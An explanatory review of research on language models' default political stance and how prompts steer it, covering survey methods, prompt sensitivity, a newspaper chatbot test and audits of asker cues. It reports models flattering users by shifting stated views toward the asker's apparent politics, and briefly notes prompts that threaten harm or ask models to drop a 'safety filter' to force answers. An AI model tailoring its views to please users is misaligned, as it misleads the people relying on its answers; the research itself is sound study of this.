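# A language model's default stance and how easily it can be steered

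## What is a default stance, and what does it mean to steer one?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Since about the end of 2022, researchers have given these models opinion questionnaires that pollsters and political websites wrote for people, and have scored the replies much as they would score a person's. Most models score left of centre. Such a score estimates the model's *default stance*, which is the distribution of positions it expresses on a question when the prompt (the text that goes into the model) contains no instruction to take a side and no information about who is asking. *Steering* means adding text to the prompt to move that stance, such as a character for the model to play or a remark about the user's own politics. *Steerability* is how far, and in which directions, the stance then moves.

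A default can be easy to overturn. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, and scored the answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about −1.07. When they added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, GPT-5 moved to +0.47, right of centre, on the same propositions with the same answer options.

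The first number may reflect a leaning that the model acquired in training and that the extra sentence overrode. It may instead be one point on a wide range of positions that the model will produce on request, and no more the model's own than the others. A third possibility is that the model fits its answers to its audience, since the added sentence was an *asker cue*, a statement about who is asking. Experiments with such cues try to test this. A *persona*, by contrast, tells the model who to be.

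### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Suppose a prompt contains a statement about taxes and two lettered options, agree and disagree, and asks for the letter alone. The first token of the reply settles the answer, so the probabilities of the two letters are the model's answer distribution for that question. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, someone who asks in ten fresh conversations will probably get both answers, even though the model has not changed.

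A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so a 70/30 split between two answers shows up as the same answer every time. The choice can change a study's conclusion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to four small models and compared the answers with national averages. When one Mistral model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its mean squared difference from the US averages was 0.188 under greedy decoding, more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069). Under random sampling it was 0.022, within the range of differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). Libovický recommends sampling,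 with dozens of samples.

Researchers who have a model's weights can read the probabilities directly, but this is often impossible with commercial models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) shows how researchers usually work around this. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most the top 20 tokens, and the researchers added up the probabilities for variants of each answer ("Yes", "yes" and so on). For GPT-5, they asked each question many times and counted the answers. Counting is practical with four possible answers, but hundreds of possible answers require many more calls. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which dealt with choices among 300 airports, estimates that each distribution takes thousands of calls.

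Another method is to ask the model to write a percentage for each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses it because an analysis by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that it outperformed the alternatives, including token probabilities. Token probabilities usually concentrate on a few answers far more than human opinion does, so written percentages may be the better way to simulate a population. But they are a doubtful way to measure a stance, because a model's estimate of how a group would answer may not match the answer it picks itself. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) studies cases where the two methods disagree even about which option is most likely. The default stance, as defined above, concerns the answers a model gives, so token probabilities and repeated sampling are the relevant methods.

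OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the prompt into system messages (from OpenAI), developer messages (from whoever built the application) and user messages, in descending order of authority. Most researchers call the first two the *system prompt*, meaning instructions that the company or developer places before the conversation and that users typically do not see. According to the 2025 document, OpenAI designed this ranking to maximise steerability for users and developers, within limits, so the company wants instructions to change how its models behave, at least in general. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

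A model's default stance may depend on its system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the system prompt that governs the model in the company's own apps. It tells the model to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and allows it to decline a yes/no answer on them. A researcher who queries the model through the programming interface tests it without that prompt. Both set-ups yield a default stance, since neither asks the model to take a side, but the two stances may differ. A measurement of a default stance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system prompt.

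Training produces the distribution. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example conversations, and usually also train it on human feedback about its replies, which makes the kind of reply people prefer more likely. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models before and after this last stage. Models with only pre-training came closest to the opinions of moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income ones. The feedback-trained models' answers were also less varied. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on questions that divide the public. These models are several generations old, so the numbers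 are of historical interest, but developers still use the same stages of training.

The same training may also make models easier to steer. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that raters tend to prefer agreement, and that rewarding their preferences plausibly reinforces *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear.

### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on the economy, personal values, religion, sex and other topics. For each one, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test has well-known critics, but *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector,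 notes that it is still commonly used to test models.

Chat models often will not pick one of the four answers unless the prompt requires it. Researchers therefore add a line such as "you have to pick one of the four options", which makes the test a *forced choice*, a format that rules out neutral or open replies. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the test on language models had done this. When they left the line out, four of their ten models gave no usable answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant one failed on about a quarter. They read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both sides. A forced score shows which way a model leans when it has to choose, but it leaves out what may be the most common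 default, which is to take no side.

Survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, have a different advantage, which is that people have already answered them. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel and used them to measure both a model's default stance and how it responds to steering. Each poll had thousands of respondents, so every question has a distribution of answers for the whole US public and for groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Researchers can then measure how far the model's distribution is from each of these.

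That requires a distance between distributions, and the common choice is *Wasserstein distance*, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Work here is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move, so moving 10% of the answers by two steps takes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, from 1 ("A great deal") to 4 ("Not at all"), and every person polled picks 1. A model that always picks 2 ("A fair amount") is at distance 1, while one that always picks 4 is at distance 3. Both models would be equally wrong under a measure that ignores the order of the options. Dividing by 3, the largest distance possible with four options, scales the result to between 0 and 1.

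Real respondents disagree with each other, which makes the Wasserstein distance harder to interpret. Say 40% of people pick answer 1, 30% pick 2, 20% pick 3 and 10% pick 4. A model that always picks 1 is at distance 1.0, because matching the respondents means moving 30% of its answers one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3). A model with the reverse distribution (10%, 20%, 30%, 40%) is also at distance 1.0, because the shortest way to match the respondents is to move 30% of its answers from 4 to 1 and 10% from 3 to 2 (0.9 + 0.1). The first model exaggerates the most popular view and the second leans the opposite way from the public, but they get the same score because Wasserstein distance doesn't measure the direction of a difference. To recover a direction, Törnberg and Schimmel compute the distance twice for each question, once to Democratic-leaning and once to Republican-leaning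 respondents, and report the share of questions on which the model is closer to the Democrats.

### Two models with the same default

Two invented models, A and B, answer the same political question, which has a left-coded and a right-coded answer. The table gives the share of left-coded answers under three prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (default) | 70% | 70% |
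| Instruction to answer as a conservative | 20% | 60% |
| Instruction to answer as a progressive | 90% | 75% |

An audit that reports only the first row does not show the difference between these models. If a conservative magazine built a reading assistant on each, with that instruction in the system prompt, its readers would get the left-coded answer one time in five from A and three times in five from B. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real audits, that models with identical baselines may behave very differently when a system prompt steers them.

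Both invented models move further right than left, but this comparison needs care because a model that starts at 70% has only 30 points of room to move left. The example is also simpler than any real audit because it has only one question. An average over dozens of questions can hide differences between topics, and Bućan and colleagues cite earlier work in which apparently moderate overall positions hid opposite extremes on particular topics.

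The second and third rows mean little without the exact text of the instruction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares an unsteered "base" state with five ideological personas, each given both as a bare label and as a description of several sentences, to test whether a political keyword is enough to move a model. Bućan and colleagues replace the whole system prompt with a persona of 70 to 250 words, written as "You believe...". A model might well behave like B under the label and like A under the long description, so steerability is always relative to a particular instruction.

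"Elasticity" would be a natural name for the size of such a response, but *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a model's tendency to return towards its pre-training behaviour when fine-tuned further.

### Chance, wording and instruction

Suppose a researcher measures model B at 70% one day and 60% the next. The difference could be chance. Even with the same model and prompt, about three in ten batches of ten samples would contain five or fewer left-coded answers, or nine or more. With 100 samples, the result would normally fall between 61% and 79%, and with 1,000, between 67% and 73%. So ten samples per prompt would usually reveal A's 50-point fall under the conservative instruction but could easily miss B's ten-point fall. Real studies reduce this noise somewhat by pooling many questions. Bućan and colleagues ran each model ten times per persona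 at temperature 0.7, but on 70 questions.

Answers may also change because the wording changed in a way that should not matter, such as "What is your view?" for "What is your opinion?", or the same options in another order. This is called *prompt sensitivity*. Taking more samples does not remove it, because each wording has its own answer distribution, and repeating one wording only gives a more precise estimate for that wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) addresses this problem in surveys of simulated respondents, whose answers vary systematically across equivalent phrasings, and proposes a statistical test that stays stable across them.

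A change in the model's answers is a response to steering only when the prompt asks for something different, as "answer as a conservative" does. To show that an instruction had this effect, a researcher can write the question in several equivalent ways, sample each many times, and then repeat this with the same instruction in front of every version. If rewording the question alone moves model B's default between 58% and 80%, a result of 60% under one wording of the instruction is no evidence that the instruction did anything. If the share falls by about ten points in every version, that is good evidence that the instruction had an effect.

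Wording and instruction are not always easy to tell apart. The order of the options is plainly irrelevant to a political position, but a multiple-choice layout may work partly as a cue about who is asking, because it can suggest a pollster or researcher.

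## How much does the default change when only the wording changes?

Most early studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models used only one wording. Of the 12 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only three varied the prompt in any way beyond repeating it. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model.

Röttger and colleagues first varied the prompt's demand that the model pick an option. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was one of the models that never picked one without this demand. They tried four increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 80% under every version. Meta's Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with the threats. GPT-4 therefore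 abstained by default on this test, and any score for it would have been based on a handful of answers.

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt's opening line, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and kept everything else the same. They tried them on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. The test's two axes run from −10 to +10, and negative numbers mean economically left and socially libertarian. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral's results ranged from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Each model moved about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside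 marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when asked for its view.

All 20 results still fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, so paraphrasing changed the size of the lean but not its direction. If two models, each tested with only one wording, had scored a point or two apart, another wording could easily have reversed their order.

The test's scoring makes such swings more likely. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 of the 62 propositions count towards the economic axis, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. Two such reversals would move the score by more than GPT-3.5's whole economic shift.

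Röttger and colleagues also dropped the answer options and asked the two models to write a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from agree to disagree on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23, and neither model's changed from disagree to agree. If the format only added noise, some answers should have moved the other way. The models probably tend to agree when given a list of options, or to disagree when writing a text, partly regardless of what the proposition says.

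### Answer order and yes-saying

A habit of agreeing matters because, on most questionnaires, agreeing tends to move the score in one political direction. On the Political Compass Test, it pushes the score the same way on 31 of the 43 propositions that count towards the social axis. A preference for whichever option comes first can also distort the score. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis but more than four points from the centre on the social one, whatever its politics.

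The strength of this order effect seems to depend on the model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer options for a small model, with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that answers moved by about a fifth of the scale. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, the average change across models was only 0.03 points, although rises in some models and falls in others would partly cancel out in that average. Whatever its size, the effect is easy to remedy by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results.

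That doesn't correct for a model's tendency to say yes, because the proposition stays the same. The researcher has to reverse the proposition too. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?", so a model that answers yes to both contradicts itself.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, did this on a larger scale. They took 239 policy statements from seven European countries' voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties. For each statement they wrote three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They gave these to six models under six instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 replies to each prompt. For comparison, six students answered some of the same statements.

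The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two sets of answers always match, 0 if they match no more often than chance, and negative if they tend to be opposites. Between a statement and its paraphrase, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89, about the same as the students' 0.90. Between a statement and its negation, where the answer should flip, the students scored −0.69 and the model only −0.36. The students' score shows that negated statements are hard for people too, but the model kept its original answer much more often than they did, a difference that a test using only paraphrases would have missed.

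Answers also varied across the six instructions. The smallest Llama 2 model gave the same answer under all of them for 36% of the statements, and GPT-3.5 did so for 83%. GPT-3.5's answers therefore varied on 17% of these policy statements, compared with 37% of the Political Compass propositions. Concrete policies may leave less room for interpretation than slogans, but the two studies also used different prompts and sampling methods.

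### Lean by topic

Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model had passed every test, and sorted them into eight policy areas. The larger models clearly favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, and supported environmental protection to varying degrees. They also supported law and order, usually a right-wing position. They had no clear stance on migration, and most had none on foreign policy.

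Some of the models' apparent left-wing lean could come from a tendency to agree with any statement, because left-wing and centrist parties agreed with the statements more often than right-wing parties did. Ceron and colleagues therefore separately analysed the statements that models rejected. The models were still closest to the left-wing parties, which makes the overall lean more credible. The researchers describe the result as political bias without a consistent worldview, since a model can have firm preferences on particular policies that do not all match one side's programme.

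If a model's answer on migration flips with the wording, that instability is part of its default, and keeping only reliable statements hides it. A single left–right score also depends on which topics the questionnaire covers. With more questions on policing and fewer on welfare, the same models would have scored further right.

### Do larger models fix this?

Ceron and colleagues found that larger models were more reliable, and they thought a left lean could be claimed with confidence only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote for or against parliamentary motions and found a similar result. Rephrasing the request sometimes flipped the votes of smaller models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the overall ideological pattern held under every version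 of the request.

Model size helps less when the material is messier. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked for a model's stance on each in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions about agreement, support and similar attitudes. The other two asked the model to write a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post. They examined Google's Gemma 3 12B in detail on 2,000 posts. At least four of its five multiple-choice answers matched on 73% of them. The reply and the comment both expressed the same stance as the multiple-choice answers on only about half of those posts, or 36% of the 2,000.

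Osman and colleagues found agreement of 48% on the multiple-choice questions for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, 64% for the one with 4 billion and 50% for the one with 12 billion. Consistency rose steadily with size in only one of the four model families, and none of these models is large by current standards.

Many of the mismatches were between taking a side and taking no side, rather than between support and opposition. When Osman and colleagues left out "neutral" and "not sure" answers, the 12-billion-parameter model's agreement rose from about 50% to 68%. Fine-tuning seems to be one reason for the neutral answers, which made up 22% of the fine-tuned model's replies but only 3% of those from the version with only pre-training. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, because "support" and "compatibility" are not quite synonyms.

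### The Washington Post's chatbot test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots. Schorr (2026) reported in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* that all of them leaned left, including Elon Musk's Grok. The Post counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

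The Post's system prompt included instructions to keep answers to 30 words, use language at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, and not give "the essay" a title. A critic reran the test on two of the models, removing these constraints in stages.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's system prompt | close to the Post's figure | 38.0% |
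| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The published figures are consistent with 30 questions per model, so chance alone could explain the gap between 43.3% and 38.0%, but not the drops further down. Deleting instructions that don't mention politics cuts GPT-5.5's left-only share by more than half. When the critic tested the prompt's sentences separately, the line about the title appeared to matter more than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. That difference was within the margin of error.

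The last row changes the questions and keeps the prompt the same. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-coded answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-coded one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the cut and 95 after it. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave left-only arguments in 36 of the 55 dropped answers, and all 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions. There is a good case for the rule, since few people would call a model left-wing for rejecting wars of conquest. But the fall in GPT-5.5's left-only share from 34% to 15.8% is evidence about the Post's choice of questions, not about prompt sensitivity.

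It is debatable whether the word limit belongs under prompt sensitivity. Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, so the limit works somewhat like a forced choice. The critic hypothesizes that models acquire a modest centre-left inclination in training and normally correct for it, but that a tight format interferes with the correction. If so, the short answers do reveal a real inclination. Röttger and colleagues object to this kind of inference because, if a model takes sides only under pressure, the side it takes is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. It seems best to measure separately how often the model takes a side and which side it takes when it does.

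AI models scored the answers in the rerun. The main judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with Sol on 91.3% of the answers given without a system prompt, and the critic checked 30 answers by hand and found no errors. These are good results, although both judges come from companies whose models were being tested.

The judges also rescored the answers that remained after the cut for whether they favoured one side at all. They found that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly, though only 15.8% had contained left-wing arguments alone. For Claude, 29.5% leaned left. The rerun shows that under ordinary conditions GPT-5.5 usually presents both sides but still tends to favour the left, so it is not evidence that the lean was an artefact. Some of that preference may not be bias. The Decoder notes that on some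 of the Post's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so an accurate answer could be scored as left-leaning.

### Three hundred versions of one test

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models using many versions of the prompt. Four models were from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The prompts varied in language (14 in total), the phrasing of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the labels on the options, and several other factors. There were too many combinations to test them all, so the study drew 300 with Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each setting of each factor appear about equally often. Each language, for example, appeared about 21 times. The researchers read the probabilities of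 the four answers directly for every prompt.

Averaged over all this variation, the larger models still scored as libertarian left. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre without being moderate. Its preferred answers pointed towards the libertarian left on exactly half of the propositions, as random answers would. The share was about 70% for the largest Gemma model. Balancing the option orders ensured that a model choosing only by an option's position or label would score zero on both axes. A central score can therefore mean either balanced views or no response to the content, and distinguishing between them requires looking at the individual answers.

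The reply format also affected the scores. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before writing out an answer, they scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when they answered multiple-choice questions directly. In ordinary chat without the extra reasoning, the shifts were smaller and not clearly different from zero. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats, so these sizes are rough.

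Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results more stable overall. With the larger models, total variation stayed roughly flat as temperature fell. At low temperatures, less of it came from random choice between answers and more from small changes in the prompt. At temperature zero, a model that favors one answer over another by 52 to 48 always gives the first, and a trivial rewording can make it always give the second.

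Personas moved the scores much further than rewording did. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 by default, +6.94 with a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. A centrist persona left models close to their default. It mostly made the largest Gemma model's answers milder: "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, while left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. The authoritarian-left persona worked only partly. Excluding the smallest Gemma model, which answered at random, about three-quarters of economic answers were left-leaning, as requested, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. Explicit refusals were too rare to explain this.

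Rephrasing can be hard to separate from steering. One wording told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The sentence names no political position, but it is an instruction to behave differently, so it seems wrong to count its effect as mere prompt sensitivity.

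### The language of the question

Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points in the Gemma and Qwen study. The personas mostly kept their relative positions in every language, and the shifts were no larger in languages with less training text. According to the study, the shifts come mainly from translation and from differences in how models process each language, and probably don't mean that the models hold separate political views in Slovenian and French.

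The prompt's language affects stance in a clearer direction when the questions are about particular countries. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models to write letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues concerning the United States or China, using the same prompts in English and Chinese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the stance of each text. On issues concerning China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's texts were entirely positive in English, compared with 30.2% in Chinese. The share also rose for the American models, from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama 3.3.

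Lim and Röttger found that, averaged over all 60 issues, switching the language changed the distribution of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models. Language mattered more for many Chinese issues, while the model's origin mattered more for most American ones. An English-only audit would therefore miss much of how these models write about China for Chinese readers. A model may also treat a prompt in Chinese as a sign that its reader is Chinese, so part of the shift could be a response to who seems to be asking.

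### What a measured default needs

Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to the setting they tested. For a default stance, that means reporting how much the results vary across wordings as well as the average. Ten paraphrases were enough to show that GPT-3.5's position could vary by about three points while staying in the same quadrant. Some versions should reverse the options and others should reverse the proposition, because paraphrases alone cannot detect a tendency to agree with any statement. If people will use the model in several languages, the reported variation should cover those languages too.

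Researchers need to report a model's abstention rate separately from its lean, as GPT-5.5's results show. Under the Post's prompt, it argued for one side in 25 of 30 answers, and 24 of those were on the left. With no system prompt and no fringe questions, it presented both sides in 81% of answers and only left-wing arguments in 16%, which leaves about 3% for everything else. It took a side much less often, but at least five in six of its one-sided answers were still on the left. The percentage of left-only answers depends on both the abstention rate and the lean, so its fall from 80% to 16% could be misread as an equally large fall in the lean alone. Researchers also need to define abstention, because an answer that presents both sides can still favour one of them.

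Results should also include the question set, preferably with scores by topic. Dropping about a third of the Post's questions halved GPT-5.5's left-only share with the same prompt, so two defaults are comparable only if they were measured with the same questions.

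## Does a model answer the person it thinks is asking?

Sycophancy occurs even on questions with no political stakes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) had scripted users tell six AI systems how they felt about pineapple on pizza and then ask for the system's view. All six shifted towards the user's preference. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.5 with users who disliked it and 8.2 with users who liked it. Most of the other systems shifted more.

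This behaviour probably comes from training on human feedback. As Timoneda describes the process, developers have a model write four to nine answers to each prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Any preference the raters have for agreement therefore affects the score. More of this training doesn't necessarily help, because past a certain point, answers that score higher are worse by the standard the raters were trying to apply. This explanation is plausible for political questions too, but the experiments below compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

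People also give systematically different answers in surveys depending on who seems to be asking, which survey researchers call an *interviewer effect*. For example, a 1988 study by Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how the interviewer's race affected what Black Americans said about race in national election surveys. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that political audits of language models have the same weakness, and they use a remedy from survey research, deliberately varying the interviewer and measuring the difference. This works better on models in one respect, because a model that gets each version in a fresh conversation has no record of the other, while a person would remember the first interview during the second.

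### Six models, six askers

Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026, with no system prompt. They first asked each model 1,643 questions without describing the asker. These were the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz (which sorts Americans into political groups) and 1,556 from Pew's American Trends Panel. They then gave each model both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, 587 questions in all, under each of six conditions. The two phases produced 9,858 and 21,132 responses, or 30,990 in total.

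By default, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the Political Compass Test, they scored between −1.23 and −0.42. A habit of agreeing can't explain these scores, because under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding a respondent who always chose "agree" would score about +0.26, which is right of centre.

Each cue was a single sentence placed before the question. One was the "As a conservative Republican" sentence that moved GPT-5 right of centre, and another was the same sentence with "As a progressive Democrat" as its opening. A third introduced the asker as a university researcher who audits AI. The table shows the share of the 500 panel questions on which a model was closer to Democratic-leaning respondents.

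| Who is asking | Closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No information (default) | 70–77% |
| University AI auditor | within 5 points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The academic cue shows that the models don't react this way to just any introduction. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest under the conservative cue, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models ended up right of centre, while GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50. Measured by average distance, the conservative sentence had about eight times the effect of the progressive one, though the ratio might differ on a scale that gave the models as much room to move left as right.

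A question counts as "closer to Democrats" even if the difference is tiny, so 14% doesn't mean that a model gave the typical Republican answer to the other 86%. But the conservative cue did move the answers a long way. On the 30 most partisan questions, it raised the models' average distance from Democratic respondents from 0.26 to 0.72, where 1 is the maximum. The main run used only one response per question, model and condition, but Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the central conditions three more times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0. The shifts under the conservative cue were similar each time.

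### What the models say the asker wants

Törnberg and Schimmel also tested what the models assume about an asker who gives no information. For the 30 most partisan questions, they dropped the instruction to reply with one letter and asked the model which letter the asker wanted to hear, and why, and then for its own answer. With no cue, 75% of replies named the option Democrats favour as the one the asker wanted to hear, and 11% named the option Republicans favour. The Democratic figure was 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican.

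In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit prompt already implies that the asker expects left-leaning answers, and that the measured left lean may result in substantial part from models accommodating that asker.

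One of the paper's results fits this explanation poorly. The models also rated the default asker's politics, and the average was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. It is unclear why a centrist would want the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the most partisan questions in the set. Perhaps the models assumed that a researcher wants the correct answer and named the option they would have chosen anyway. In that case, their own lean would explain what they expected the asker to want, not the reverse. The probe can't distinguish these explanations, because a model with a fixed left-wing position could produce the same 75%.

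Models are also limited in what they can reveal about their own reasons. A model's explanation is more generated text, and the computation behind it may differ from the one that produces an answer when nobody raises the subject. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this and treat the replies only as evidence about behaviour. The probe may even change the behaviour, because a model might answer differently after writing down what the asker wants to hear.

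### Accommodation or instruction?

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is slightly ambiguous. Grammatically, the opening phrase describes the asker, but people often begin requests to chatbots with phrases like "As a lawyer, explain...", which assign the model a role. The sentence may therefore work partly as an instruction to adopt a persona. Törnberg and Schimmel grant that some instruction-following "almost certainly contributes", but argue that it can't be the whole explanation.

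Their first argument is that the models expected a Democratic answer under the default prompt, which contains no political instruction. This is evidence about the default prompt, but it is only weak evidence about how the conservative sentence works. A model that treated the sentence as an instruction to play a conservative would probably also report that the asker wanted conservative answers.

They also point out that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80 across the six), whereas ideologically committed models should have resisted an instruction. But the same correlation would appear if every model simply obeyed and gave roughly the same conservative answers, because those that started further left would have further to move. The correlation may also depend on the choice of scale.

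Two cues that the paper discusses much less seem to be more persuasive evidence. In one, the asker says "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes". Heritage is a conservative think tank, but the sentence is hard to read as telling the model to play a role. It still moved answers substantially to the right, though less than the partisan cue did. The equivalent sentence about the progressive Center for American Progress had little effect.

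Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *GermanPartiesQA*, reject the word "sycophancy" for shifts like these. They gave six commercial models 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice website, with a prompt that introduced a leading politician by name, party, gender, year of birth and education. The prompt began either "I am", which makes the politician the asker, or "You are", which makes the model play the politician. They expected the models to adapt completely to "You are" and only partially to "I am", but the results were hard to tell apart.

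The 2024 version of *GermanPartiesQA* gives detailed figures for GPT-3.5. The score is the model's percentage agreement with the politician's own party, counting half a point when only one of them is neutral.

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
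| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

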